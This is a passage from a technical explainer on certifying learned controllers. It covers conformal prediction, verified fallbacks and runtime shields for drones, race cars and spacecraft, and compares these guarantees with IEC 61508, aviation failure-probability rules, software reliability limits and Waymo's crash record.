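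In the simulation, the quadcopter had five seconds to fly nine metres past three obstacles, two of which formed a narrow gap. The predicted limit covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter passed through the gap. With a comparison method that estimated the disturbance using a conventional observer, coverage was only 50% and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. When the researchers stopped the network from learning during flight, coverage was still 94.0%, but the margin became too wide for the quadcopter to get through the gap.

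This demonstration uses single flights, so it can hardly test a long-run rate. At 20 updates a second, each of the ten thresholds receives only about nine outcomes in five seconds. The simulated force also includes random noise, and if the noise changes at every step, the force can jump faster than any fixed K allows. The good coverage is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

### Adding a verified fallback

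The cost-aware and staggered methods both assume that a safe action exists. The simplex architecture is designed to provide one. An untrusted controller runs the system while a monitor checks a safety condition, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the condition is about to fail. This prevents a bad prediction from causing a violated margin, provided that the monitor reacts in time and the trusted controller can still recover from the state in which it takes over.

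A fallback that works now may not work a second later, so the planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) accepts a plan only if it keeps a safe fallback available. An aircraft coming in to land always has a path it can take to abort the landing and reach open space, and a drone crossing a road always has a place to land. The fallback does not rely on the learned vision system, so it still works when that system gives the controller wrong information.

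The researchers use a conformal method to calibrate the monitor that detects such vision failures. The calibration data come from runs of the same planner with a perfect monitor, which is available in simulation. This reduces the distribution shift that arises when the calibration data come from a different controller. They tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The recovery manoeuvre has a proof under the stated models, but the monitor still has a statistical error rate, and if it misses a failure, the system does not use the fallback.

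*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tested a similar design on a full-scale racing car, driven in the rain at up to 20 metres per second. The racing line had no safety certificate, so the car relied on a certified recovery mode and a monitor that triggered the switch to it. In one corner, the monitor scheduled the switch 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation, which is about 19 metres at top speed. The median tracking error fell from 0.38 before the switches to 0.04 after the recoveries.

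The certificate covers the fallback's recovery, but the monitor triggers the fallback based on predictions from the car's existing software. If the car runs wide earlier than predicted, it has less room to recover than the monitor calculated.

### A deadline for recovery

A monitor can also take over too readily. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a spacecraft whose learned controller works out during flight which actuators, the devices that turn the craft, have failed. In simulation, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect, while a conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none.

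A safety shield monitors this controller and enforces nine rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. A computer-checked proof shows that the shield's predictions are sound. When the shield detects a problem, it puts the spacecraft into a safe hold. But a controller that is still identifying a fault can look like one that has lost control. If the shield latches, keeping the spacecraft in safe hold once triggered, it can stop a controller that would have recovered by itself.

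Shojaei's solution is a recovery deadline calibrated by split conformal prediction, with recovery times in place of prediction errors. The shield takes over only if the controller has not recovered by then. With 99 recorded faults and a target of 5%, the deadline would be the 95th shortest recovery time, and the controller would miss it with probability at most 5% on a new recoverable fault that is exchangeable with the recorded ones. With this certificate and a shield that allows for adaptation, the system stayed 94.5% autonomous and still caught failures to recover.

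The statistical assumption now matters more for autonomy than for safety. If new faults take longer to repair than the recorded ones, the shield interrupts too many recoveries and the spacecraft does less useful work, but it is in safe hold. Even after retraining, the controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside its training range, so it matters that the deadline limits how long the other faults can continue.

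The shield must keep enforcing its hard limits while it waits, or a deadline that is too long could allow damage before the shield acts. The safe hold must also actually be safe, which is easier to arrange for a spacecraft far from any obstacle than for a robot in a crowd.

### A full prediction set with a learned fallback

A prediction set that contains every possible outcome cannot be wrong, but it rules out every ordinary action, so the controller must use its fallback. ACI's long-run bound holds whether or not the fallback is safe.

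Guo and colleagues account for this in their crowd-navigation robot. When too many errors accumulate, the method sets the margin to infinity. The robot then checks its planned path and alternatives such as holding still, slowing down and braking while turning, but none passes because none can keep an infinite distance from people. The robot brakes anyway. The infinite margin therefore removes a possible prediction error from one part of the bound but adds a step to the part that counts steps without a certified manoeuvre.

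When the working level in adaptive conformal filtering falls too low, the margin becomes infinite and the learned safe policy takes over. The method counts this step as a success because the theorem then guarantees only that the next safety value is above minus infinity, which is always true. The theorem would still hold even if the safe policy drove into an obstacle every time it took over. Huriot and colleagues state that their method does not certify the safe policy and only decides when to prefer it to the task policy.

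The safe policy's failures at these moments do not affect the update either. In the first car test, a success raised the level by 0.01 and an error lowered it by 0.04. If an error takes the level from zero to −0.04, the safe policy drives for at least the next four steps, and the level rises on each of them whatever happens. Large overestimates during this time do not count as errors, but they still enter the list of past scores, so they may widen later margins.

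The bound on low safety values applies only to the task policy's actions. In CarGoal at α = 0.1, the safe policy chose the action on 46% of steps, some with a finite margin and some with an infinite one, and the bound does not cover any of these steps.

A learned fallback can also fail for the same reason as the filter that activates it. The safe policy picks the action with the highest estimated safety value, using the same network whose overestimates triggered the switch. If the network makes random mistakes, the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. A separately trained fallback would reduce this problem, though it could still fail in conditions absent from both networks' training data.

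Engineers can certify a learned fallback by counting its failures over independent hand-overs, as they would for any finished controller. But the moving threshold changes when hand-overs happen, and hand-overs become more common in unfamiliar conditions, so the recorded ones may not represent those the fallback will face. Engineers can add random speed and steering to the tests, as in the car simulation, but the certificate will cover only the mix of disturbances they chose.

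## What safety standards and operating records measure

Industrial safety standards already use a measure of how often a fallback fails when it takes over, called the probability of failure on demand. Regulators adopted such measures long before adaptive conformal inference existed. Neither the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, nor the American aviation guidance of 2024 mentions the scenario approach or conformal prediction, so any match between their measures and the two guarantees is an inference.

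### Failure on demand and failure per hour

IEC 61508 applies to electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The measure depends on how often the function has to act, and PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, puts the dividing line at once per year.

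Below that threshold, the standard limits the average probability of failure on demand, which Pepperl+Fuchs define as the system's unavailability when it is needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
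|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also gives the first set of bands as risk reduction factors. A SIL 2 valve makes the accident it guards against 100 to 1,000 times rarer.

The SIL bands apply to the average probability of failure, so a device can be less reliable than its band for part of the time. For example, suppose a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of two per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. Just after a test, the valve almost certainly works, but just before the next one, there is a 1.7% chance that it is broken. The average over the year is 0.9%, which falls in the SIL 2 band, although the probability is in the SIL 1 band for the last five months before each test.

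The per-certificate guarantee is closer to this measure than the long-run error-rate guarantee is, because it also gives the chance that a finished system fails the next time it is needed. A fallback with a certificate at ε = 0.05 would fall in the SIL 1 band if hand-overs were rare and resembled the recorded ones. Certifying it at ε = 0.001, which requires 13,809 failure-free hand-overs, would bring it to the boundary of SIL 3.

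The hourly measure applies to the main controller because it acts continuously, and here the comparison looks much worse. The station robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 errors an hour, while even SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most prediction errors are harmless, but to meet the SIL 1 limit, no more than about one in 180 million could lead to a dangerous failure, and neither guarantee covers that fraction.

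Researchers typically set α and ε between 0.01 and 0.2. They can't simply lower these values to one in a million to match the standard, because a single error could then block an ACI robot for more than a day, and a certificate would require 13.8 million encounters.

Engineers check a system against IEC 61508's hourly bands by calculating how often random hardware faults, such as a sticking relay, will cause it to fail. Software mistakes are systematic faults, which cause a failure every time the same inputs arrive. The standard deals with these mainly by prescribing how to develop and check the software. A neural network's bad prediction looks more like a software mistake than a stuck relay, since the same camera images produce the same wrong answer. The hourly figures may still be a useful yardstick for a learned controller, but the usual hardware calculation does not show whether the controller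 meets them.

### Average risk and the risk of one flight

Civil aviation ties the permitted probability to the severity of the outcome. The rule for large aircraft has the same number in the United States and Europe, 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these values:

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Average probability per flight hour |
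|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion flight hours.

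The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. The manufacturer has to justify this prediction before the aircraft enters service, usually by calculating the probability of the failure on a typical flight and dividing by the flight's length. The result is expressed as a long-run rate, like ACI's, but it is based on a probability for a fixed design under stated conditions, as in a certificate. ACI's bound is not based on such a probability.

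Regulators came to regard even this average as insufficient because it can hide the risk from latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, an aircraft might have a main pump that fails once in 10,000 flight hours and a backup pump that has a hidden fault on one flight in 100,000. Losing both would be catastrophic. The average probability of that is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the aircraft meets the limit. But on a flight with an undetected backup fault, the risk is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 times the average.

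The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2014-02* (2014) defines specific risk as the "risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". The agency was concerned about flights on which the aircraft is one failure away from a catastrophe, or on which the risk exceeds the permitted average.

EASA added limits on such risks in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. They apply to catastrophes that take two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to add further protection. Then two limits apply on top of the average:

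- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining probability of a catastrophe must be remote, which means on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- The probability that a hidden failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000.

The two-pump aircraft exceeds the first limit by a factor of ten. It would pass if the main pump failed once in 100,000 hours and the backup had a hidden fault on one flight in 10,000, even though the average would still be 10⁻⁹.

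The FAA and EASA gave somewhat different reasons for the change. The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), cited accidents and incidents caused partly by weak standards for latent failures. The old rules had allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could lead to disaster if a second failure occurred. In its proposal ten years earlier, EASA had found no pressing safety problem and relied more on the benefits of common rules.

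Neither guarantee limits the risk under a particular condition, which aviation calls specific risk. For the station robot, such conditions include rush hour and encounters with runners. Engineers can get closer to limiting this risk with a certificate by sampling rush-hour encounters separately and certifying the robot for those, but they can do this only for conditions they know about and can record.

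### What aviation does without a number

Aviation rules require more than a low probability of catastrophe. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and designers have to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. There are narrow exceptions, such as physically implausible failures. According to the FAA, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because the inputs and methods are too uncertain.

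The FAA does not use numerical probabilities for some hazards. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define scenarios from which to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests of the equipment instead. It also exempts jammed flight controls from numerical analysis because determining the probabilities is not practical, and it considers the probability of a crew or maintenance error impossible to quantify at present.

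In a reply to Airbus, EASA explained that for development errors, such as mistakes in design and software, a goal like "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. The more serious the possible outcome, the more rigorously the manufacturer has to check requirements, code and tests.

When aviation regulators cannot get a credible probability, they ask for a design that limits the consequences of failure, or for evidence about how the system was developed. They don't accept a long-run frequency as a substitute. This practice is relevant to arbitrary distribution shift, and a fallback that works without the learned predictor would fit it.

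### Rates that nobody can test

The strictest figures are hard to check by running the system. If a system runs for t hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most 3/t times per hour. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper edge of SIL 1, they need 300,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 machines running continuously can accumulate in under two weeks. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same machines would need about 340 years.

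Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from this kind of calculation that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also examined two alternatives. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these models still need too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that an accident requires all of them to fail together. If two versions each failed once in 30,000 hours, and did so independently, the probability of a joint failure in any given hour would be about 10⁻⁹. But nobody can assume independence, since programmers may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, and demonstrating independence at this level would take as much testing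 as before.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayesian statistics. On their analysis, if we know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has about an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 99% chance of surviving another ten. Certificates don't include such predictions about the next period of operation without a prior. The analysis also shows how little a clean record proves on its own. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

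*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the software of SIL 4 systems, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Aircraft manufacturers get to 10⁻⁹ by calculation, as with the two pumps. They measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to observe, and multiply them where the parts fail independently. This approach is hard to apply to a neural network because its weights don't have individual failure rates, and two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same pedestrian.

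For cars, the best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

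### The driverless-car record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
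|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but no uncertainty in the human rate. The first interval is the widest because it is based on three crashes, but chance still cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

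The comparison is also uncertain for reasons other than chance. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the last row but has no estimate for the other two rows, so its advantage in those rows probably looks smaller than it is. The comparison adjusts for where in a city the cars drive but not for the time of day, and crashes are more common late at night. It excludes motorways, and the cities have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the record does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

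Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and one death raises it to about 435 million.

To compare the driving record with the standards, we need a rate per hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, they have an injury crash about once in 100,000 hours and a crash with a serious injury or death about once in 6 million hours. At that speed, human drivers would have a crash of the more serious kind about once in 300,000 hours. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, whereas IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures of the system itself. Still, they show that a fleet can be far safer than human drivers and have serious crashes far more often than once in a billion hours.

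### What the record says about the next trip

Waymo's record is a realised frequency, like the error count in the station robot's log. It combines miles from different cities, years and software versions, and the mix changes quickly. An update from Waymo (2026) covered just over 220 million miles through March, so nearly a fifth of the present total dates from the next three months.

Judging by the record, a five-mile ride has about a one in 300,000 chance of a crash that injures someone. This is a sensible first estimate, but it assumes that the ride resembles the average past mile. Injury crashes have been 1.65 times as frequent per mile in Los Angeles as in Austin. The risk may be very different on the first ride in snow or the first with a new software release, and the average contains little or no evidence about either.

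The average also reacts slowly to a bad release. A release with ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, used for a million miles, would cause about six extra crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, well within the statistical uncertainty. Examining each release separately would help, but it leaves fewer crashes to count. Over 50 million miles, if a release doubled the rate of serious crashes, Waymo would expect about one instead of about 0.5, a difference too small to detect. Minor injuries would give an earlier warning, since the expected number would rise from 34 to 67 if the fault affected minor and serious crashes equally.

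Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deployment, by assessing each candidate version against acceptance criteria. This assessment is part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process works. Aviation similarly judges a particular design before anyone rides in it and measures a long-run frequency afterwards. Unlike ACI, a crash record does not push the rate back towards a target. If the rate rises, people have to notice and withdraw the software.
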